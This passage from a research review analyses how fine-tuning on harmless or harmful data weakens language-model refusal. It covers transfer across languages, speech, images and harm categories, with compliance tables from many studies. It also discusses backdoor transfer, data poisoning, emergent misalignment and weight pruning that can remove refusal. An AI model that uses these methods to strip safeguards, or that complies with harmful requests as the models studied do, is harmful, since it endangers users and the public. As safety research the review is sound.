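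The paper gives exact rates for the smallest model in each family and three of the training languages:

| Model | Trained on | English, before | English, after | Training language, before | Training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | | |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
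| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on harmless data made it comply with harmful requests more often in every language tested. Its compliance in English rose more after training on Hindi data than on English data. After training on Hindi data, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often in English but less often in Hindi.

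Qwen3-0.6B complied less often in every case, but it probably did not become safer. Before training, it already complied with 83.2% of harmful requests in English, so it had little refusal to lose. After training, it answered fewer harmless requests too, which suggests that it was getting worse at answering anything. When Hawkins and colleagues trained the models for even longer, compliance often dropped to zero, which they attribute to a collapse in ability. Malik and colleagues saw the same "safety-by-failure" in PALO.

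The larger models generally changed less, but Gemma-3-4B was an exception. After training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English barely changed after training on English and mostly fell after training on other languages. This is the best evidence in either study that refusal in one language can weaken without weakening in another. If training had damaged a single refusal step shared across languages, compliance in English should have risen too.

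Another possible explanation, which Hawkins and colleagues raise, is that training on Portuguese made Gemma better at answering Portuguese requests of every kind, including harmful ones. Before training, the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, perhaps because they answered badly in those languages. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text in each language, and found a consistent change only for Irish. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model can become better at following Portuguese instructions without becoming better at predicting Portuguese text.

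Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that training in other languages has a larger effect than training in English. In about two-thirds of cases, training in another language increased compliance in that language by a larger factor than English training increased compliance in English. But growth factors exaggerate changes that start from a low rate. Gemma-3-1B's compliance grew by a factor of 3.4 in Portuguese and 2.2 in English, yet as a share of the possible increase, the changes were almost equal (0.52 and 0.51). In Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese training had a small effect, but it was larger than that of English training by both measures.

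#### Checks on the result

To see whether the changes came from unusually forceful training, Hawkins and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a gentler form of LoRA. Refusal still shifted, but in a different pattern. Gemma-3-1B's English compliance reached 44.1% after gentle training on English and only 36.8% after gentle training on Portuguese, although Portuguese had been more damaging under the stronger training. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Hindi, its Hindi compliance rose slightly to 25.3% under the gentle training, whereas it had fallen to 13.7% under the stronger training. Ranking languages by how much they endanger refusal is therefore not very useful unless the ranking holds across training settings.

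Changes in general ability did not explain the results. Scores on a short knowledge test rose along with harmful compliance in Gemma-3-1B, but fell as compliance rose in Llama-3.2-1B. The amount of text available in a language did not explain much either. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language increased more for languages with a larger presence online, but there was no significant relationship in the other four models. Bad translation may have affected the Irish results, since reviewers found 17% of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% for any other language.

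The researchers also looked for an explanation inside the models by calculating a refusal direction from English requests, at a layer about four-fifths of the way through, and measuring how far fine-tuning shifted it. In five of the six models, fine-tuning on English caused the largest shift but often left compliance closest to its starting level. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts accompanied the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the smallest shifts accompanied more refusal.

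Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as a difference in defaults. On their account, a small shift leaves a model uncertain, and some models then tend to comply while others tend to refuse. This explanation is speculative. Their measure captures only the distance of each shift and not its direction, which could matter more to whether the model refuses. Their plots show that English training moved the models in a different direction from training on the other languages.

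### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how often the models complied with harmful requests before training. Poppi and colleagues' models complied with almost none, so their compliance could hardly fall, while Hawkins and colleagues' smallest models complied with 30% to 83% of the English requests. Even if both studies had used the same training data, only Hawkins and colleagues could have found many decreases.

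The data do seem to matter, but how much depends on the training method. For Llama-3.1-8B, two other studies together cover harmful and harmless data, each with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The results for harmful data come from Lee and colleagues, from the runs in which they froze nothing, and those for harmless data come from Guo and colleagues. All four combinations used 100 training examples and were tested in English, and the model complied with 4% to 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

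| Training data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | over 90% | over 90% |
| Harmless | 75.4% | 2.4% |

The two studies used different test requests, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the large one is clear enough. Harmful data remove refusal by either method because every example trains the model to comply. Harmless data affect refusal only as a side effect, and with so few examples LoRA changes the model too little for this to show. Hawkins and colleagues used harmless data with LoRA, the combination that weakens refusal least, so other influences, such as the model family or the language, can make the most difference there.

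Using LoRA does not reliably preserve a model's safeguards, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 additional safety examples, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0%, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 100 harmless examples. Compliance rose to 24.5%, ten times as high as in the model without the additional safety training. They offer no specific explanation for the increase.

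Model size is a less convincing explanation. Hawkins and colleagues repeated a small part of their experiment, with English and Hindi data and gentle training, on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The families still behaved differently. After training, Llama complied more often in English, especially when the data were in English, while the Qwen models complied less often. Poppi and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, so size cannot explain why the two studies' results differ for that model.

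Larger models seem to be more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mixed small amounts of harmful material into harmless training data for 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster, although Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that LoRA could remove a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals. Neither study tested transfer between languages, so they suggest only that size would not prevent the initial damage to a model's safeguards.

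*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless datasets weaken refusal more when they resemble the data from a model's safety training. That training is mostly in English, which could explain why harmless English data raised English compliance more than Hindi data did in Llama-3.1-8B. But Hindi data did more damage than English data in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models under the stronger training, so similarity to the safety data cannot be the only influence.

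### Teaching a model a new language

Companies often fine-tune models on harmless data to add a language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) did this to a Llama-3 model with Newari, a language of Nepal with very little text online, and with two artificial languages. Afterwards, the models gave unsafe answers to 28–44% of harmful requests in English and 44–67% in the new language. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4o series gave unsafe answers to 7% of requests in English and 31% in the new language.

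*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites this result and Poppi and colleagues' as evidence that adapting a model can undermine its safety in several languages. But the higher rates in the new languages do not show that training removed refusal there, because the original Llama model didn't understand those languages and had no working refusal in them. Training enabled it to answer in the new languages, and its existing refusal seems to have extended to them only partly.

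### Do other learned behaviors spread as easily?

If models carry any new behavior from one language to another, then the spread of compliance is weak evidence about refusal in particular. Research on backdoors offers a comparison, because planting a backdoor adds a behavior instead of removing refusal. A backdoor is a behavior that a model learns to produce only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare word.

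Backdoors sometimes transfer well between languages. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted them through training data in one or two languages. In BLOOM and GPT-4o, the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time in more than seven of twelve languages, and more capable models were more susceptible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and found no transfer in any of 24 combinations of model, method and language pair. The paper suggests that its three models were not multilingual enough.

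Results also vary between models of similar size. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), transfer succeeded 71.6% of the time in Gemma-7B, but 18.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 13.5% in Aya-8B.

The figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful one here, because Poppi and colleagues found that harmful English training raised this model's compliance to over 55% in Italian, Bengali and Arabic. Backdoor success and harmful compliance are different measures, and the two studies trained the model differently, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, if harmful compliance had spread simply because Llama applies everything it learns to every language, the backdoor should have spread well too. It mostly didn't, which is modest evidence that the languages share something specific to refusal.

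## Fine-tuning on text, images or audio and testing in another modality

Typed requests enter a model as tokens, whatever their language, while spoken requests enter through an encoder and a projector. Training on either kind of request might therefore leave the model's refusal of the other unchanged. Few researchers have tested this. The closest test compared speech and text in two audio language models, which responded in opposite ways.

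### The same questions as speech and as text

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless spoken questions with short factual answers, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They started from 6,083 recordings by speakers from 11 English accent regions and used the quarter, half or three-quarters that were closest in meaning to harmful requests. They used LoRA and trained only the backbone. As a control, they trained on transcripts of the same recordings, with the same settings and number of steps. They ran no control for Kimi-Audio because its public training code works only with audio.

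They then gave the models the 520 AdvBench requests as synthetic speech, and a classifier decided whether each answer was harmful. These are the compliance rates after training on the closest quarter of the recordings:

| Model | Before | After training on speech | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

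Both models refused often enough before fine-tuning that their refusals could have dropped a lot. The largest change came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on transcripts, and it was only 0.16 of the possible increase. Harmful training data usually cause a much larger change, but none of the training data here was harmful.

The results for Audio Flamingo 3 are fairly consistent, with transcripts lowering its compliance and speech raising it at all three amounts of data. For Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts did more damage than speech in most settings, but this ranking is less certain. Training on speech brought its compliance to 9.42% with a quarter of the data, 12.50% with half and 2.69% with three-quarters, so changing the amount of data can move the rate by more than the seven points that separate speech from transcripts. The paper reports one figure for each setting and does not indicate how much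 repeated runs would differ.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect of fine-tuning did transfer from text to speech. The transcript training included no audio, but after it the model answered 85 of 520 spoken harmful requests, up from one. This may not happen with every dataset. When Roh and colleagues trained the same model on two other sets of harmless speech, its compliance stayed below 2%, and they ran the transcript control only on the first set.

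Two of the more heavily affected speech-trained models could still reason after fine-tuning. Accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 4.0 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and rose by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Does the projector explain the difference?

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model connects sound to its backbone. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's compressing projector places speech far from typed words in the backbone's input space, where the refusal learned from text is fragile. Training on speech then erodes refusal of spoken requests, while training on transcripts does not. Qwen2.5-Omni has no such compression, so on their account speech and text overlap and training on either can weaken refusal.

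*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) offers some independent support, reporting that vision-language models tend to be less safe the further their image embeddings lie from their text embeddings. If the same holds for sound, it could explain why Audio Flamingo 3 complied more often than Qwen2.5-Omni to begin with. The finding doesn't show which kind of training would do more damage.

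Part of Roh and colleagues' argument is also hard to follow. They say that fine-tuning on transcripts spares refusal in Audio Flamingo 3 because typed words enter the model where it learned to refuse. They give nearly the same reason for why transcripts are especially damaging in Qwen2.5-Omni. Both explanations could be true if fine-tuning on transcripts damages refusal of typed requests in both models and refusal of spoken requests only in Qwen2.5-Omni. But they tested only spoken requests, so there is no evidence on whether refusal of typed ones changed.

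Their other results for speech are a bigger problem for the explanation. Besides choosing recordings by meaning, they chose some at random and some by how much they sounded like the harmful test recordings. All of these went through the same projector:

| Model | Recordings chosen by | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Meaning | 20.19% | 14.23% | 32.12% |
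| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound | 2.88% | 2.88% | 3.65% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Chance | 13.85% | 18.27% | 24.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Meaning | 9.42% | 12.50% | 2.69% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sound | 23.46% | 23.27% | 2.50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Chance | 5.19% | 12.31% | 10.96% |

Training on speech chosen by sound made Audio Flamingo 3 refuse more than it had before, almost as much as training on transcripts did. If speech erodes refusal because of where the projector puts it, this speech should have eroded refusal too. In the last column, the two selections each contain three-quarters of the recordings, so they must share at least two-thirds of their contents, yet one left compliance at 32% and the other at 4%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech chosen by sound eroded refusal more than the transcripts did, which reverses the ranking of the two modalities.

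Both models have backbones from the Qwen2.5-7B family, which helps the comparison, but they differ in more than their projectors. Their developers trained them differently, and Roh and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for Qwen2.5-Omni as for the other model. Two models are too few to show which of these differences matters.

A single speech synthesizer produced all the test recordings, and an experiment that Roh and colleagues describe as exploratory suggests that this could greatly affect the results. Training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of harmless recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests had raised its compliance to 87.12%, the highest rate in the study. When the researchers added café noise to the same training recordings, compliance after training was 0.96%, and with traffic noise it was 18.46%. They suggest that café chatter makes the training data less like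 the clean, single-speaker sound of the test requests. If so, harmless training may mainly weaken refusal of speech that sounds like the training data, and results for one synthetic voice may not hold for human speakers.

### What happens to the refusal signal

Roh and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the models still recognize harm after training, but more direct evidence about refusal itself. At each layer they computed a refusal direction of length one, comparing spoken requests that the original model had refused with those it had answered, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. They then measured how far the activations for all 520 requests point in this direction:

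signal = average of (activations · refusal direction)

In both original models, the signal rises steeply between layers 20 and 26. The table gives approximate values at layer 26, after training on recordings chosen by meaning.

| Model | Training | Signal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 186 | 7.69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Speech, a quarter | 34 | 20.19% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Speech, three-quarters | 8 | 32.12% |
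| Audio Flamingo 3 | Transcripts, a quarter | Near the original | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 310 | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech, a quarter | 37 | 9.42% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Transcripts, a quarter | 42 | 16.35% |

In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal matches the model's behavior well. Speech suppresses the signal, more strongly where compliance is higher, while transcripts preserve it. The difference in compliance is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the classifier.

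The drop in the signal matches compliance less closely in Qwen2.5-Omni. The paper describes transcripts as suppressing the signal more than speech does, consistent with the higher compliance, but its values for a quarter of the data show the opposite, 42 against 37. The signal also fell by almost 90% while the model gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten. Even Audio Flamingo 3, after losing 96% of the signal, gave no harmful answer to two-thirds of the requests. Some of those answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful, because the training taught the models to reply in a few words. If they were refusals, the models must be able to refuse with very little of this signal.

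One reason may be that the direction is a poor estimate of refusal. For Qwen2.5-Omni it is based on a single answered request, so it could reflect that request's topic or wording. The estimate for Audio Flamingo 3 is better because it uses 40 answered requests. The researchers did not alter the signal in either model to see whether refusal changed with it. When Foo and Lee did this in Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect was already large at layer 16. The later signal may therefore partly reflect a decision that is mostly settled by then.

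Roh and colleagues also present audio models as unusual in losing refusal without losing recognition, because they think fine-tuning a text model overwrites both. Guo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since Llama, a text model, still formed a leaning towards refusal after fine-tuning on harmless data. If recognition does survive in audio models, they are probably not unusual in this respect.

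### Training on harmful pictures

Whereas Roh and colleagues trained only on harmless data, Gulati and Raval (2026) used harmful data in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They fine-tuned Google's vision-language model Gemma3-4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each paired with a question about the person and an answer full of racial stereotypes. They then asked the model 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 ordinary text-only questions. For each question, they sampled three answers, had a judge model score them for misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the worst score.

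The average was 70.71 on the image questions and 41.19 on the text questions. The gap was widest with the smallest LoRA add-on tested, which had rank 8 (the rank sets how many weights the add-on has). The model with this add-on scored 39.12 on images and 1.19 on text, while the original model scored 1.37 on images.

There are several reasons to doubt the apparent finding that the smallest add-on made the model misbehave only with pictures, while larger add-ons let the misbehavior spread to text. If correct, this finding would be good evidence that a change made with images can stay with images.

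The two test sets contain different questions, and those about photographs are more like the training data than the general-knowledge ones. Asking the same questions with and without a picture would have avoided this. The judge is also told to count misdescribing an image as a sign of misalignment, a mistake that is impossible in the text test. One answer that described a skydiving scene not in the picture scored 95. Part of the gap could therefore come from the model getting worse at describing images.

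The crucial figure may also be wrong. Gulati and Raval report 39.12 ± 1.51 both for the smallest add-on and for a much larger one trained on data that was only 10% harmful. A copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence. Such a mistake would not affect the gap between 70.71 and 41.19 at rank 128.

Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. The researchers did not train a version on harmful text alone, so they can't tell whether the model misbehaves more with images because it was trained on images or because images bring out bad behavior regardless of the training data. They also placed the add-on in both the vision and the language parts of the model, so some of the change may lie in weights the model doesn't use for text-only questions.

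The study also did not measure refusal, since none of the test questions asked for anything harmful. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced that effect in language models in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. For example, an apparently rapid recovery after corrective training mostly disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. A single model trained on a single set of faces is therefore weak evidence about images in general.

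### What learning to see does to inherited refusal

Developers usually make a vision-language model by fine-tuning a finished language model on images with captions, and then on harmless questions and answers about images. This fine-tuning happens before anyone tries to remove the safeguards. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found that all three vision-language models it tested gave harmful answers more readily than the language models inside them.

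Harmful material in the training data could have caused that. To rule this out, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered unsafe text and images out of a standard dataset before training Llama-2-Chat 7B on it. The model's compliance with typed harmful requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and it kept rising as training went on. Its scores on general text tasks hardly changed. Training on harmless images with text can therefore weaken refusal of typed requests, though the text alone could have caused this.

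The average combines two sets of typed requests with very different results. On SorryBench, compliance rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised to get past safeguards, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%, and this set makes up most of the average. The original model had also been excessively cautious. It refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The new model refused 19.6% of them, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering.

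The new model complied with 96.2% of harmful requests with images. The original model could not take images, so there is no rate from before training, and the high figure doesn't show that the same damage was more severe for images. The training may have removed very little refusal of images, because the original model had none.

#### Erosion and failure to follow

A model can become unsafe in a new modality either because training erodes its existing refusals or because it gains an ability that those refusals don't cover. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) separates these two causes in a text model. After Llama-3-8B learned to work with text that had been transformed without changing its meaning, its safeguards failed on 40.3% of harmful requests in that form. They still rarely failed on ordinary text, so erosion can't explain the failures.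 Adding refusal examples in ordinary text to the training lowered the failure rate only to 38.3%, while adding examples in the transformed form restored much of the refusal.

Something similar happens with images. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave three vision-language models 1,110 harmful typed requests that make sense without a picture. They tested each request alone, with a harmless photograph, and with a blank image. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

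| Model | Request alone | With a blank image | With a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 56.87% | 61.53% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 38.51% | 31.80% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 52.36% | 57.09% |

A blank image adds no information, and the harmful words are the same in every column. The models had kept almost all of their refusal of these requests when typed alone, but adding an image often stopped them from refusing. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with an image, even a blank one, produce activations in a different region from text alone. When they shifted the activations back towards the text region, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to requests with photographs fell from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%. This supports the idea that the model could still refuse, but the image kept refusal from being triggered.

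The gap was smaller for a second set of requests, which used known jailbreak prompts. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of these without an image and 21.52% with a photograph. Disguised requests therefore draw unsafe answers more often than plain ones even without an image, which may help explain why Lee, Kim and colleagues saw so much more compliance with typed requests. The two studies also used different backbones and judges.

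Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, likewise argue that visual training obscures a model's ability to refuse without destroying it. They blame training data in which the model almost always does what the user asks. They trained vision-language models on ordinary examples mixed with harmless questions about medical images, to which the answers were refusals. The models then refused many more harmful requests that included images. However, this training could have taught the models to refuse afresh, so the result does not show that the inherited ability survived. Liu and colleagues' comparison is more convincing evidence that it did, because removing the image restored refusal without any training.

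Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when images already fail to trigger them. Lee, Kim and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had identified as important for recognizing harmful requests, and repeated their training. The average of the model's compliance rates for text and images fell from 75.3% to 66.4%, mostly because of a drop in text. Freezing weights can protect a model's existing refusals but can't make images trigger them.

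More recent work suggests that images are still weak triggers for refusal. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied harmless-looking questions that become harmful when combined with a picture. They found that models give limited attention to the risky parts of the picture, and that these parts trigger refusal only weakly.

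Further training on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards of a finished vision-language model. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the backbone of Qwen2-VL-7B on general image-text data, and the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38%.

### Which combinations remain unmeasured

The table below groups the evidence by training data and type of test request. "No data" means there appears to be no published result.

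| Training data | Typed requests | Requests with images | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Compliance rises sharply in text models, as Poppi and colleagues found | No data | No data |
| Harmful images with text | Misalignment only, from Gulati and Raval | Misalignment only, from Gulati and Raval | No data |
| Harmful speech | No data | No data | No data |
| Harmless text | Depends on the model and method, as Guo and colleagues and Hawkins and colleagues found | No data | Falls in one model and rises in another, as Roh and colleagues found |
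| Harmless images with text | Rises, as Lee, Kim and colleagues found | High afterwards, with no earlier rate to compare | No data |
| Harmless speech | No data | No data | Rises in most settings, as Roh and colleagues found |

The most important gap is in the first row. Harmful text is easy to obtain, and fine-tuning on it reliably removes a model's refusal of typed requests, but researchers do not seem to have trained a multimodal model on harmful text alone and then measured its refusal of requests made in pictures or speech. The reverse experiment, training on harmful images and testing with harmful typed requests, also seems to be missing. As late as November 2026, *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cited only Gulati and Raval on removing safeguards from vision-language models by fine-tuning.

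Fine-tuning on harmful text would probably also weaken refusal of harmful requests made with images or speech, because all three modalities depend on the same backbone and every harmful example trains the model to comply. The results for harmless text don't show whether this is true, because they come from two models whose safety changed in opposite directions, and harmless data have unpredictable effects even within one modality. A test would also need models that refuse more harmful requests with images than LLaVA-1.5-7B does, because of the ceiling effect.

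The gap in the last row would be the easiest to fill. Roh and colleagues already have models trained on harmless speech, and giving those models the AdvBench requests as text would show whether the training also weakens their safeguards for typed requests.

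## Removing refusal for one kind of harm and testing others

Tests across harm categories need different requests for each category, such as malware or hate speech, whereas tests across languages or modalities can translate the same requests or read them aloud without changing their content. Models also refuse some kinds of harm more reliably than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) started with eleven categories of harmful questions but kept only the seven in which its models refused more than 80% of the time. A ceiling effect is more likely in the other four, because the models already complied more often and compliance had less room to rise.

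### Rewarding harmful answers in one category

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In this training, a model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Answers scored higher the more they violated a safety policy. They trained each version on only eight requests, all from the same category, which was one of six: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, or violence and extremism. They then tested every version on 16 categories.

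A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, and the average was about 4.6. A model that scored 5 on nine requests and 1 on a tenth would have the same average. Versions scored only slightly higher in the category they were trained on than in the others. The main exception was the version trained on privacy requests, where compliance spread less widely. Kabir and Tiganj don't explain this, but the models may have answered some of the eight privacy requests even before training, which would have left them less to learn.

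The comparison by category covers only the trained models, so some of the high scores could be in categories where the original models already complied often. On a separate collection of harmful requests, both original models complied less than a quarter of the time, so training had plenty of room to raise compliance overall, but perhaps not in all 16 categories. The researchers also did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary between runs.

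A more basic worry is that the reward taught the models to go along with any request. If so, uniform scores across categories would be weak evidence about how a model stores refusal. Models given the same kind of training on a mix of categories provide some support for this worry. Asked about things that don't exist, Llama made up an answer 97% of the time, up from 16% before training, and Qwen's rate rose from 61% to 99%. But further training can reduce made-up answers without much reducing compliance with harmful requests. After a little more training that rewarded admitting what it couldn't do, Llama made up answers only 2% of the time, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. In Qwen, the made-up answers fell only to 79%.

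The models trained on a mix of categories could still recognize harm. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the models to rate harmful requests instead of answering them, the ratings were close to those of the original models. Telling the models to think about safety before answering lowered Qwen's average harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. These results fit the idea that the training disabled a refusal step shared by all categories but left the models able to recognize each kind of harm.

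After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, the safety instruction lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, about as large a drop as after reward training. The paper contrasts the two methods by saying that the fine-tuned models hardly responded to the instruction, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj also found that versions trained on different categories had activations more like each other's than like the original model's. They take this as a sign that every category leads to the same unsafe state. However, models trained the same way may end up similar whatever the subject. A version trained the same way on harmless requests would have shown how much of the similarity comes from the harmful training data.

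### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also lead to broader bad behavior when the training requests are harmless. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), describing an earlier version of the study, explains that the requests were harmless but the code in the answers contained hidden vulnerabilities. After this training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was much weaker in smaller models such as Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B.

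Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusal in that the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests, for example by suggesting a scam to someone who wants to earn money quickly. A model that has only lost refusal complies with harmful requests and may otherwise behave well. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, emergent misalignment also appears in base models, which have not been through safety training. It therefore can't consist only of losing trained refusals.

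The way misbehavior spreads may still be informative about harm categories. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a request from its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one combination, and tested it on all twelve. In Qwen2.5-14B, misbehavior varied little with the topic and more with the task, and it was usually most common when the test task matched the training task.

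Harm categories differ mostly in topic, but the harmful test requests in every category tend to ask for the same few things, such as instructions or a piece of writing. If lost refusal spreads the way emergent misalignment does, this similarity may partly explain the near-uniform scores across 16 categories. A fairer test would also include harmful requests to summarize or critique something.

### Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

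Instead of training models to comply, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, set a small number of weights to zero, which is called pruning. They were looking for the weights that a model needs in order to write a harmful answer, and gave each weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss on a harmful answer

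Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Poppi and colleagues discarded the sign when scoring fine-tuned weights, but here a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce harm. The researchers kept any weights also important for following ordinary instructions. They deleted about 0.0005% of the model's weights, or 40,000 in a model with eight billion.

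To test transfer, they chose which weights to prune using harmful answers from one category, then measured harmful output in another. The categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. Some requests belong to two categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data, so they left out any that overlapped with the test category. They also disabled refusal beforehand, so that a drop in harmful output would reflect a loss of ability and not just more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, pruning based on any one category substantially reduced harmful output in all the others.

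Even pruning based on all the categories did not completely remove the ability to give harmful answers. When the researchers chose the weights using AdvBench answers and tested on AdvBench requests, pruning cut Llama's harmfulness score by 97% at the best setting that caused little loss of factual knowledge. On a separate benchmark, which also supplied the five test categories, pruning lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

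#### How far the weights overlap

The sets of weights for different harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with a set chosen for answering trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues describe the overlap with the trivia set as nearly zero. Their method explains some of this contrast, because they had already excluded the weights that matter for ordinary instructions. The trivia set is also a weak control, since trivia answers are a few words long and harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions. Weights for writing harmless instructions, such as recipes, would make a better control.

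Two other controls are more convincing. Deleting random weights, matched to the harmful set in number and size, had almost no effect on harmful output. When the researchers used the same method to try to prune factual knowledge, the models' harmful output and trivia scores fell at roughly the same rate. So the method doesn't isolate every ability as cleanly as it seems to isolate harmful output.

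#### Ability and refusal

These results concern the ability to produce harmful answers, which is different from the decision to refuse. A model could write every kind of harmful answer using the same weights but have a separate refusal for each kind. To see whether ability and refusal depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned each in turn:

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmfulness (0–1) | Refusal rate | Explaining harm (1–5) | Harmless requests judged harmful |
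|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | For harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | For refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | For harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | For refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 0% |

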